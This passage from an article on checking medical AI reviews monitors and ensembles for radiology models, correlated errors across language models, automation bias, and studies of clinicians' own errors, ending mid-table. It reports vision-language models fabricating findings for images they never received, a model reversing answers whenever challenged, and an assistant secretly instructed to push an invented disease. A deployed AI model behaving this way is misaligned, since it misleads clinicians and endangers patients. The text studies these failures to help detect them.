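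The table shows the trade-off for four conditions. The counts come from the study's published rates, and the counts of false reports are rounded to the nearest ten.

| Finding | X-rays with the finding | Correctly reported, before and after | Falsely reported, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 101 | 32 → 15 | 340 → 30 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 444 | 196 → 99 | 920 → 160 |
| Enlarged heart | 188 | 100 → 66 | 720 → 220 |
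| Fluid in the lungs | 241 | 47 → 29 | 370 → 60 |

A radiologist who reviews every X-ray might welcome 310 fewer false reports of pneumothorax, even if 17 true ones are lost too. Those 17 could matter more in a system that decides which patients a doctor sees first. Someone who sees only the rewritten report may never know that the original mentioned a pneumothorax. Marking the statement as doubtful would warn the reader without hiding the finding.

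The system also depends on its classifier. Guo and colleagues trained it on X-rays from the same collection as the test images, so it may do worse at other hospitals, and it may have learned shortcuts of its own. If it had learned to recognise chest drains instead of the pneumothorax itself, the system would remove correct reports of pneumothorax in patients who had not yet been treated.

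## Using several models to check one another

CheXPoT compares a report with the output of one separate classifier. A hospital can also run an ensemble, giving the same case to several models and checking whether they agree. A single model tends to repeat its mistakes when it is run again, but models with different designs and training may make different ones. An ensemble helps less the more often its models are wrong about the same patient.

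### Five networks that monitor a hemorrhage detector

Many hospitals use commercial AI to look for intracranial hemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) on head CT scans, but the suppliers seldom disclose how these products work. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Stanford University, describes a monitor called the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) that needs only the product's yes-or-no answer.

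EMM consists of five neural networks of different sizes and designs. The researchers trained each network to detect hemorrhages using 18,370 scans from a public competition. The product and the five networks analyze each new scan separately. EMM then counts how many of the five networks' results match the product's and shows the radiologist how much to trust the product's answer.

| Product's answer | More confidence | Same confidence | Less confidence |
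|---|---|---|---|
| Hemorrhage | All 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
| No hemorrhage | All 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |

A "no hemorrhage" result counts as doubtful only if all five networks contradict it. In doubtful cases, the radiologist may disregard the product and read the scan as usual.

Fang and colleagues tested EMM on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 1,315 of which showed a hemorrhage. The table gives the results for a product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. (The paper calls the cases "positive" and "negative", and its totals add up only if these words refer to the product's answers.)

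| Product's answer | All 5 networks agree | At least 1 disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Hemorrhage, correct | 632 | 151 |
| Hemorrhage, wrong | 21 | 39 |
| No hemorrhage, correct | 847 | 697 |
| No hemorrhage, wrong | 117 | 415 |

The product was right in 91% of the cases where all five networks agreed with it and in 65% of the others, so agreement helps predict whether the product is right. The researchers found similar results for an open-source detector. They had trained the detector on one half of the competition scans and EMM on the other half.

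Hemorrhages are rarer in most hospital departments than in this test set, so Fang and colleagues recalculated the results for a prevalence of 30%, close to the rate among their inpatients, and for lower rates, including 5%, close to the rate in their emergency department. The published rates convert to roughly the following counts.

| Per 1,000 scans | 30% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
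| Hemorrhages the product missed | 121 | 20 |
| Missed hemorrhages that EMM flagged | 23 | 4 |
| Correct "no hemorrhage" answers that EMM flagged | 11 | 14 |
| Hemorrhages the product wrongly reported | 26 | 36 |
| Wrong reports that EMM flagged | 8 | 11 |
| Correct reports that EMM flagged | 9 | 1 |

The researchers concluded that at 5% prevalence, flagging "no hemorrhage" answers is not worth the false alarms. They compared a relative gain in accuracy of 0.41% with a false alarm rate of 1.4%. But the gain is for the product's "no hemorrhage" answers only, while the false alarm rate apparently covers all scans. The comparison also gives a missed hemorrhage no more weight than an unnecessary review, though a hospital might well accept 18 extra reviews to find four missed hemorrhages.

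The researchers calculated the gains by assuming that radiologists correct every error EMM flags, but no radiologist in the study used its signal. They also seem to have chosen the thresholds and measured the gains on the same scans, which would make the gains look larger than they would be on other scans.

The 117 missed hemorrhages in the "all 5 agree" column are a more serious problem, because EMM would have marked these wrong answers as deserving more confidence. According to the published rates, all five networks disagreed with the product on only about 100 of the hemorrhages it missed. EMM therefore gave false reassurance slightly more often than it gave a warning, and it did neither for the remaining 315 or so missed hemorrhages. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that unanimous errors could give clinicians false confidence.

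The product's errors and the networks' errors were correlated. The five networks unanimously missed 22% of the hemorrhages that the product missed (117 of 532), but at most 5% of those it found. If the errors had been unrelated, the two shares would have been about the same. The unanimous errors mostly involved very small hemorrhages or features that closely resemble hemorrhages, such as calcium deposits. In 281 scans that radiologists annotated in detail, the volume of blood was the main factor in whether the networks agreed on a hemorrhage. The shared errors probably arose because the scans were hard to read, and a sixth network of the same kind would likely fail on many of them too. EMM's ability to detect errors improved with each added network up to about four or five, then levelled off by some measures.

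### Why independence matters

Suppose three models each fabricate a finding in 20% of cases. If they do so independently, all three fabricate in 0.8% of cases (0.2³), so disagreement between them exposes nearly every fabrication.

Now suppose that a cue in the text, such as a question that presupposes a fracture, misleads all three in 15% of cases. Each model still fabricates in 20% of cases overall, so its accuracy alone reveals nothing. If q is each model's overall fabrication rate, c is the share of cases with the cue and n is the number of models, and the remaining fabrications are independent, then

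P(all fabricate) = c + (1 − c) · [(q − c) / (1 − c)]ⁿ

| Number of models | Independent | Shared cue in 15% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.02% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 15.00% |

If the models are independent, each one the hospital adds makes a unanimous fabrication much rarer, but with the shared cue the rate can never fall below 15%, no matter how many it adds.

The cue also gives a doctor less reason to trust agreement among the models. When one of the three models fabricates, the other two also fabricate in 4% of cases if the models are independent (0.8 ÷ 20) and in 75% if they share the cue (15 ÷ 20). A majority vote is less reliable too, because at least two of the three models fabricate in 10.4% of cases without the cue and 15.8% with it, which is only a little better than the 20% for a single model.

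These figures count any fabrication. When models describe findings in their own words, independent fabrications will seldom match, so disagreement can reveal fabrication even if every model is wrong. For example, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named different tissues for the same missing slide. If every model is wrong on a yes-or-no question, they all give the same answer, so comparing them won't reveal the fabrication.

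### How often different models share their errors

The largest measurement of shared errors comes from language models answering general multiple-choice questions without images. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. For each pair, they took the questions both models got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

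| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Buying models from different companies may help less than hoped. Pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on HuggingFace after adjusting for accuracy and other features. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

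More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A hospital that builds an ensemble from the best available models may therefore get less variety than it expects. But mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this pattern. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error, and this would happen most often with accurate models. An especially plausible wrong option would also produce agreement between models that had no training in common.

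An older comparison, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found that all 37 of its models answered the same 160 questions wrongly, out of more than 12,000. On one of these questions all 37 models chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 of them did. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options for each question, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one.

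Kim and colleagues' measure covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it leaves out how often that happens. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes it. Each model answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairings per question for any two models. The measure is

shared failure = pairings with the same wrong answer / pairings with at least one wrong answer

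Suppose one model chooses the wrong option, B, in three of its five runs, another does so in four, and both are correct in their other runs. At least one model is wrong in 23 of the 25 possible pairings of their runs, and both choose B in 12 of those, so the shared failure is 12/23, or 52%. For any two of the fabricating models in the earlier example, it would be 11% if they erred independently and 62% if they shared the cue, provided that they always fabricated the same finding. A hospital should want to know the shared failure because it shows what proportion of the errors made by either model a comparison would miss.

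Comparing joint errors with the number expected by chance also works for medical questions. When Asadi and colleagues ran MedXpertQA-MM without its images, GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro were wrong on 56%, 51% and 62% of the 2,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 354 questions (0.56 × 0.51 × 0.62 × 2,000), but they were all wrong on 514. On the microscopy questions in MicroVQA, the number was close to what independent errors would produce. How often models are wrong on the same questions therefore depends on the questions as well as the models, so a hospital can't apply the figure from one task to another.

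The models made these errors without images, so the errors show only that the wording misled the models or failed to help them on the same questions. Together with the missed hemorrhages in the EMM study, they are still reason to doubt that medical models err independently.

Shared errors also distort studies in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers to grade the other models. Each grading model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. The overestimate was especially large for some models from the grading model's own company. Researchers who use a model to decide whether a radiology report contains a fabrication should therefore check a sample of its decisions against those of clinicians.

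### A coordinator that repeats the question without the image

Comparing several models' answers cannot reveal that they all rely on the same text cue, but asking each model again without the image might. MARCUS, a system for reading heart tests, uses this idea. O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues (*MARCUS*, preprint, March 2026) built it from three vision-language models, one each for ECGs, echocardiograms (ultrasound of the heart) and cardiac MRI. A coordinating program, the orchestrator, sits between these expert models and the user. The preprint outlines the checks, which work roughly as follows for a patient with several tests.

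1. The orchestrator sends the question to each expert model together with the images from that model's type of test.
2. It asks again in different words and with counterfactual versions of the input.
3. It asks the same question without any image.
4. It compares the answers. If an expert model's answer with the image is no different from its answer without it, the orchestrator treats the answer as a possible mirage.
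5. It compares the findings from the different tests, since an ECG and an ultrasound of the same heart should be compatible, and combines them into one answer.

According to Asadi and colleagues, the expert models on their own described missing images about as often as the leading general models did. With the orchestrator, they never did so, and diagnostic accuracy did not decline. This evidence comes from the team that built MARCUS, and Asadi and O'Sullivan are the first two names on both preprints. The team has released the models, the code and the benchmark, so other groups could repeat the test.

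A mirage rate of zero is easy to achieve by comparing runs with and without the image, because the rate covers only cases in which no image arrives. In those cases, the run that should have included the image has exactly the same input as the run without it. Their answers will match apart from random variation, so a program that compares them should detect the missing image nearly every time. Ordinary software that checks for a missing file would achieve the same result with less computation.

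Checking is harder when the expert model has the image but ignores it. The comparison could expose this too, but it will also flag sound answers, such as a correct "normal" for a routine ECG when the model would have answered "normal" anyway. Judging the checks requires knowing how many ignored images they catch and how many sound answers they flag, and the mirage rate measures neither. Comparing the probabilities behind the answers, as CAS does, could distinguish some of these cases.

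MARCUS also did much better than general models on diagnosis. On patients from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, it was right 87% to 91% of the time for ECGs, 67% to 86% for echocardiograms and 85% to 88% for cardiac MRI. On cases that combined several kinds of test, it scored 70%, compared with 22% to 28% for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But MARCUS's expert models were trained on 13.5 million heart images and 1.6 million questions, which could explain most of this lead. Running MARCUS with the orchestrator's checks switched off would show how much those checks contribute.

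Other systems have models debate each other. Lu and Su observe in *Dialectic-Med* that a model often invents visual details to support its first diagnosis, so their system has an opponent agent challenge that diagnosis. Debate can correct an error only if the opponent has evidence that the first agent lacked or ignored. If both rely on the same misleading history, the opponent may object to sound and unsound diagnoses equally often. In a similar result from Gurram, having other models verify MedScope-4B's answers changed how readily the system reported a lesion but did not make it better at telling erased lesions from intact ones.

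### Choosing models that fail differently

Comparing models works best for catching errors that only one model makes, such as inventing a fracture that nothing in the question suggested. It misses errors that the models all make for the same reason. The right addition to the ensemble depends on that reason.

If the text causes the models to make the same errors, the ensemble needs a model that receives only the image. An image-only pneumothorax classifier can't be misled by the wording of a question or by a radiologist's earlier report. EMM has this advantage because its networks receive only the scan.

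If the common cause is a shortcut in the image, adding more image-only models may make matters worse. Three classifiers trained on the same public collection could all have learned to rely on chest drains, and would then all miss the small pneumothorax in the man who had not yet been treated. The ensemble would need a model trained on other data, preferably data where drains and pneumothorax do not usually occur together. EMM's five networks differ in design but learned from the same scans and labels, so they could share such a shortcut. It is unknown whether the commercial product also used those scans.

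If the models make the same error because a finding is hard to see, changing the input or the hospital may not be enough. Fang and colleagues suggest training EMM on artificial examples of small hemorrhages and of features that resemble them. Until someone shows that this works, radiologists should not read a scan less carefully just because the models unanimously report no hemorrhage.

A text-only model can also be useful, because it shows what the answer would be without the image. It should serve as a comparison, not a vote. In the clinic where 90 of 100 patients with fever and a cough have pneumonia, a text-only model answers "pneumonia" for everyone. If the vision-language model also relies on the history, the two will outvote an image-only classifier on all ten patients who have something else, even when it correctly classifies a tumour as not pneumonia.

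The pattern of answers is more informative than the number of votes. The table assumes that the vision-language model has answered "pneumonia".

| Image-only classifier | Text-only model | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | No pneumonia | The image supports the answer, even though the history does not |
| No pneumonia | Pneumonia | The answer may have come from the history |
| Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Both point to the same diagnosis, so the model could have used either |
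| No pneumonia | No pneumonia | The finding may be fabricated, or the model may have combined weak signs from both |

None of these patterns proves which information the vision-language model used. The image-only classifier can be wrong, and a separate text-only model may use different clues in the history than the vision-language model does. Running the vision-language model itself without the image, as MARCUS does with its expert models, is a closer comparison, though it won't reveal whether the model relies on a shortcut in the image.

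A hospital can measure how often an ensemble's models fail together before relying on it. In the example of three models that each fabricate in 20% of cases, 500 cases with known answers should contain about four unanimous fabrications if the models are independent and about 75 if they share the cue. Even a fairly small test can distinguish these two possibilities, but only if it includes enough cases in which the text suggests the wrong answer. In routine cases, the history and the scan usually suggest the same diagnosis, so models that all rely on the history will look accurate, and their agreement will seem to confirm the diagnosis.

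## How clinicians make the same errors, and how well they catch the model's

Instead of adding more models, a hospital can leave the final check to a clinician, as most writers on clinical AI expect. Clinicians know what a sensible answer looks like and can examine the patient. But they also overlook findings in plain view, and what someone has told them can change what they see in a scan. A clinician who tends to make the same mistake as the model is a poor check on it.

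### Looking at something without noticing it

Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules. In the last scan, the researchers added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, which faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 did not report seeing it. According to the review *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked directly at it.

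Eye tracking has the same weakness as a model's heat map. A recording of where those 12 radiologists looked would suggest that they had examined the gorilla, yet they would have written the same report without it.

Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice an unexpected object while attending to something else. It is not always a fault. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts missed the large version more often than novices did. They see this as a sign of expertise, since experts filter out what the task does not require. The gorilla in the CT scan was also irrelevant to finding nodules, so a reader who found every nodule could still have missed it.

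That defence does not apply to findings that matter to the patient. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews five radiology studies, and in some of them the unexpected object was clinically relevant, such as a large breast mass. It also describes "satisfaction of search", in which noticing one abnormality makes a radiologist less likely to notice others. If the man with the small pneumothorax also had an obvious broken rib, a radiologist might report the rib and miss the pneumothorax.

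### Expected findings and absent ones

A radiologist normally reads the referral before the scan. A line such as "fell from a ladder, pain on the left side" shows where to look, but it could also lead the radiologist to mistake a faint shadow for a fracture. Separating the two effects requires a swap test for people, in which radiologists read the same scan with different histories. This is harder than testing a model, because a radiologist may remember the scan. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists read mammograms without AI, then with it six weeks later. Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice are close to a swap test, because they change what the radiologist is told but not the scan.

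Radiologists also report findings that are absent. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain scans, including some on which an AI tool marked an aneurysm that was not there. When they read those scans without the AI, they recorded at least some suspicion of an aneurysm in 34 of 90 readings and rated the other 56 as unremarkable. Some of these scans contained harmless variants that look like an aneurysm, such as a funnel-shaped widening where an artery branches. Mistaking such a variant for an aneurysm differs from a model's error of describing a scan it never received, because the reader is misinterpreting something in the image.

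Doctors also write statements that the notes do not support, but these are often not errors. For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two senior medical students checked 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients leaving hospital and marked the unsupported statements, which are common in such summaries. A doctor may know something that nobody wrote down, or that appears in another part of the record. A model that writes a summary from the notes has no other source, so the same statement can be a fabrication when the model writes it. A model trained on doctors' summaries may also learn to add such statements, which is why the researchers looked for them.

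### What the error rates are shares of

In a 2026 preprint by Chanda, Wies and colleagues, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians first answered questions about skin diseases without help. The table lists their errors alongside those from the aneurysm study and from tests by Lotfinia and colleagues and by Gurram.

| Readers | Errors | Out of |
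|---|---|---|
| 46 physicians, dermatology | 215 (29%) | 736 answers |
| 3 radiologists, chest X-rays of graded difficulty | 15 to 33 each (19% to 41%) | 80 X-rays, all with the finding |
| 2 radiologists, other chest X-rays | 28 and 36 (14% and 18%) | 200 X-rays, half with the finding |
| 9 readers, brain arteries | 34 (38%) | 90 readings of scans without an aneurysm that had misled the AI |
| 2 trainee physicians, several kinds of image | 23 (36%) | 64 readings of healthy images |

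None of these is a rate for routine work. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 routine X-rays, 100 of which show an abnormality, and misses 30 of the 100 but raises no false alarms. The radiologist is wrong on 3% of all the X-rays and 30% of the abnormal ones. On a test set in which half the X-rays are abnormal, the same radiologist would be wrong 15% of the time. A vendor could compare its model with any of these three figures, and the choice would greatly affect how good the model looks.

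Researchers also tend to choose difficult cases, since easy ones do not separate good readers from poor ones. The aneurysm scans are an extreme example because a machine had already misread each one. Readers may also behave differently in a test than in routine practice. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues studied this with screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They compared new readings with the original ones from routine screening, where cancer is rare. A radiologist who sees cancer in half the cases may become quicker to suspect it.

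Error rates from routine work undercount errors, because an error is recorded only if somebody finds it. A missed nodule that never grows may remain undiscovered. A fair comparison of clinicians and models therefore requires both to read the same cases.

### Telling real X-rays from synthetic ones

A study in *Radiology* made such a comparison in March 2026, though on an unusual task. Tordjman and colleagues showed 17 radiologists and four vision-language models 264 X-rays. Half were real, and the other half were generated by ChatGPT or RoentGen, a chest X-ray generator from Stanford. The table combines figures from *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA, with an average from ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026).

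| Correctly classified as real or synthetic | ChatGPT set, several body parts | RoentGen set, chest |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, average | 75% | 70% |
| Radiologists, range | 58% to 92% | 62% to 78% |
| Models, range | 57% to 85% | 52% to 89% |

On the ChatGPT set, where guessing would give 50%, GPT-4o scored 85% and GPT-5 83%, while Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below 60%. GPT-4o missed some of the fake images even though it had generated them. All four models are older than the commercial ones that Gurram tested. Radiologists with more years of experience did no better than those with fewer, but specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists.

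Like the gorilla, the fake X-rays were easier to miss when the radiologists weren't looking for them. Before they knew the study's purpose, the radiologists rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT images and then answered whether they had noticed anything unusual. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) reports that only seven of the 17 (41%) mentioned AI-generated images. *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, in The Straits Times, says accuracy "rose" from 41% to 75% once the radiologists knew the purpose, but the 41% is a share of radiologists and the 75% is a share of images.

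Radiologists would not be a practical safeguard even if they knew about the risk. If one X-ray in 1,000 were synthetic and a radiologist classified 75% of both kinds correctly, the radiologist would wrongly suspect about 250 real X-rays while looking for one fake. Tordjman and colleagues recommend invisible watermarks and digital signatures that the hospital attaches when it takes the image.

The study shows that neither group is reliably better at recognising fakes. It does not compare how well they diagnose disease or test whether they use the evidence in a real scan.

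### Radiologists who receive wrong advice

Clinicians who check a model's answer usually see it before they have settled on their own. To measure the effect of this, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

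The aneurysm study tested a similar effect by having each reader assess every scan with and without the AI's marks. The table gives the share of mammograms rated correctly and the number of aneurysm-free scans rated unremarkable. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the mammogram figures.

| Experience | Mammograms, correct advice | Mammograms, wrong advice | Brain scans, no AI | Brain scans, false AI mark |
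|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence one could have checked, and the mammogram results are a strong example. Even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the advice was wrong. Part of the gap may come from correct advice helping the radiologists, because the 80% was measured with advice. The aneurysm study avoids this problem by comparing readings with and without AI. Its very experienced readers showed no change, but the study had only nine readers, so a few individuals could account for the pattern.

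Real products are probably wrong less often than 12 times in 40. If the advice were wrong for 50 of 1,000 mammograms and the radiologists reacted as they did in the experiment, the least experienced would rate about 40 of the 50 incorrectly and the most experienced about 27. They might do worse, since people who rarely see a system fail have less reason to look for failures.

Warnings and training do not seem to stop clinicians from following wrong AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level without AI. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably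 in odds, because a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold). The same review reports that adding an explanation does not reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer.

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares physicians trained in AI who receive erroneous AI recommendations with those who receive error-free ones. A newsletter, AI-Rx, gives figures that appear to come from this study, with accuracy of 84.9% in the control group and 14 points lower in the other group. The newsletter attributes the difference to AI exposure. If the figures do come from this study, both groups received AI advice, and the difference was due to the errors in it.

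Less experienced clinicians seem to gain the most from good advice and also to lose the most from bad advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. A hospital that introduces AI to support its junior doctors at night is therefore relying on the doctors least able to catch the model's mistakes.

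### Wrong answers with convincing sources

Showing clinicians where an answer came from can make it easier to check. CORA, Chanda and colleagues' system, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and attaches citations to its answers. In a study of CORA, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

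The published counts also show how the physicians dealt with each kind of answer.

| | Physician right at first | Physician wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 473 decisions, 467 right in the end | 171 decisions, 110 right in the end |
| CORA wrong | 48 decisions, 31 right in the end | 44 decisions, none right in the end |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of these (34%). In 44 of the 92, the physicians had started out wrong themselves, so they could hardly be expected to correct the model. In the other 48, they had started with the right answer but gave it up in 17.

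CORA's answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so a physician who copied every answer would have been right more often than the average physician who checked them. Checking corrected CORA's errors in 31 decisions, but in 61 others physicians who had been wrong rejected its correct advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this opposite tendency algorithmic aversion. These results don't establish that physicians should copy a model's answers, because the questions came from public test sets that a model may have seen in training and lacked the information a doctor gets from meeting the patient.

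Citations that seemed to support CORA had a large effect on physicians, helping them when CORA was right and misleading them when it was wrong. When CORA was right and the physician wrong, the physician switched to the right answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) if at least one source seemed to support it, and in 17 of 50 (34%) if none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if one did.

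Trusting the citations was sensible on average, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most of the physicians found a supporting source, compared with 65.8% of the others. The few wrong answers that come with a plausible source are dangerous because the physician has checked the evidence and found it convincing.

Chanda and colleagues did not randomize which answers had convincing citations, so they cannot show that the citations changed the physicians' minds. A physician who already believed CORA's answer may have been more likely to see support for it. The 35% also depends on only 23 decisions. No group simply answered twice, so some of the 110 corrections may have come from thinking again.

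### An invented disease

A language model can suggest a disease that does not exist. Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would accept such a suggestion in *Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis*. According to a Japanese news article, *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？* (山下, 2026), the researchers gave 41 doctors brain MRI cases and a diagnostic assistant based on a language model. They had secretly instructed the assistant to propose "neurocadmiumatosis", a made-up disease, as the most likely diagnosis.

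Eighteen of the 41 doctors (44%) put the disease on their own list of possible diagnoses. The 44% is the share of all the doctors, although the article's headline attributes it to trainees. All 18 were among the 26 doctors with six months of neuroradiology or less (69% of that group). None of the 15 with more training listed the disease, but the group is small enough that the true rate among better-trained doctors could still be as high as about 20%.

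Of the 18 doctors who accepted the invented disease, 15 still ranked the correct diagnosis first and put the invented one second or third. Their median confidence in the invented disease was 37%, compared with 80% for the diagnosis they ranked first. The assistant raised the doctors' overall accuracy from 52% to 61%, and those who accepted the invented disease improved as much as those who rejected it.

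A score based on the top diagnosis would hide the error, because it would count those 15 doctors as right. The harm would come later, if a doctor ordered a test for the invented disease or another doctor found its name in the patient's record and took it seriously.

The doctors could have caught this fabrication by looking up the name. An invented finding in a scan is harder to catch, because checking it means reading the scan again, which is the work the model was supposed to save. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify.

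### Catching errors in practice

Results were better in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of the medical model AMIE. The cardiologists who used it reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. When a cardiologist oversaw the model, most hallucinations were detected and the assessments contained fewer errors overall. The cardiologists often described the hallucinations as mild. In one, AMIE assumed the patient's sex, and in another it mentioned a feature of the heart muscle that was not in the MRI findings.

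Errors like these are relatively easy to find because a cardiologist can compare AMIE's text with the text it received. The 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' reports, so it leaves out any hallucination they did not notice.

A hospital could plant errors in reports to estimate how many its doctors overlook. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave physicians four written radiology reports to interpret, one of which contained either a misplaced examination finding or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. The same method would work with AI-written drafts, as long as someone removes the planted errors before they reach a patient's record.

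In principle, doctors could also learn from experience which of a model's answers to distrust. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) studied this with fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. Physicians treated the patients one at a time and saw the results. Although these showed that all the patients were equally sensitive, the physicians struggled to learn that the classification was wrong. In a real hospital, feedback usually arrives much later, if at all.

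The clinician may also cause the model's error. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes a 2026 study in which a language model suggested diagnoses from 12 readers' written descriptions of brain MRI findings. The model was more accurate when experienced readers wrote the descriptions, though these readers gained less from its help. If a reader overlooks a lesion, a model that receives only the reader's description cannot find it, and its agreement with the reader adds no evidence that the description is complete.

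### How the two kinds of error compare

Error rates for both models and clinicians depend on the task. CORA gave the wrong answer in 12.5% of decisions and the unaided physicians in 29%, but on the X-ray authenticity test the best radiologist did better than the best model on one set of images and worse on the other. Neither comparison is strong evidence of whether a model used its input.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people in the United States each year. A similar total for AI would depend mainly on how widely hospitals used it, so harm per error is a more useful comparison. By that measure, AMIE's mostly mild hallucinations are much less serious than Gemini-3-Pro's diagnoses of treatable heart attacks from ECGs it had never received.

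Doctors may also be better than models at showing doubt. In the Lille study, they were much less confident in the invented disease than in their first choice, so a colleague who asked how sure they were would have had a warning. MedGemma's confidence about mammograms instead rose when the image was blank. But doctors can't express doubt about something they didn't notice, and most of the radiologists in the gorilla study missed the gorilla altogether.

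A radiologist's blind spot affects only that radiologist's patients, whereas a model's can affect patients at every hospital that installs it. Radiologists can also share errors, however. Two radiologists picked at random from the 24 in the gorilla study would both have missed the gorilla 69% of the time. A developer can correct a model everywhere at once, but an update can spread a new error just as widely. Training can introduce such errors, like the failure on pneumothorax that arose while Gurram was training MedScope-4B.

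When two doctors disagree, they can explain their reasoning to each other and find the mistake. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a review, reports the argument that an algorithm can never adequately justify its reasoning in this way. AMIE corrected its hallucinations when the cardiologists asked about them, but this is only limited reassurance, because a model may change its answer whenever someone objects, as the one in *Conviction Without Evidence* nearly always did.

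A doctor's explanation can be wrong too. A radiologist who looked straight at the gorilla image inserted in a lung scan, but didn't notice it, could truthfully say they had checked that part of the lung. A model is easier to test because a tester can run it a thousand times with and without the evidence, and earlier runs don't affect later ones.

Most authors covered by the same review hold that physicians remain responsible for clinical decisions even when they delegate tasks to AI. This position is clear and gives the patient someone to hold accountable. But only the developer or the hospital can test whether the model ignores the scan, so it is hard to justify holding the doctor solely responsible for an error that such a test would have revealed.

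### Equal rates, different patients

One view is that a hospital should only require a model to match the human error rate. Medicine has always relied on people who overlook findings and follow suggestions, and nobody requires radiologists to prove that they used every part of a scan. If a model makes fewer errors than the doctors it assists, delaying it until it passes tests that no doctor has taken will harm patients. If human errors are as common as the American estimate suggests, even a small improvement could prevent many deaths.

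The opposing view is that two readers with the same error rate can harm different patients. Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax and 80 of them already have a chest drain, as in the collection that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined. A radiologist who misses a tenth of the cases, regardless of the drain, misses 10 patients, about two of them untreated. A model that relies on drains finds every treated case and half of the untreated ones, so it also misses 10 patients, all of them untreated.

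| | Missed, with a drain (80 patients) | Missed, without a drain (20 patients) | All missed |
|---|---|---|---|
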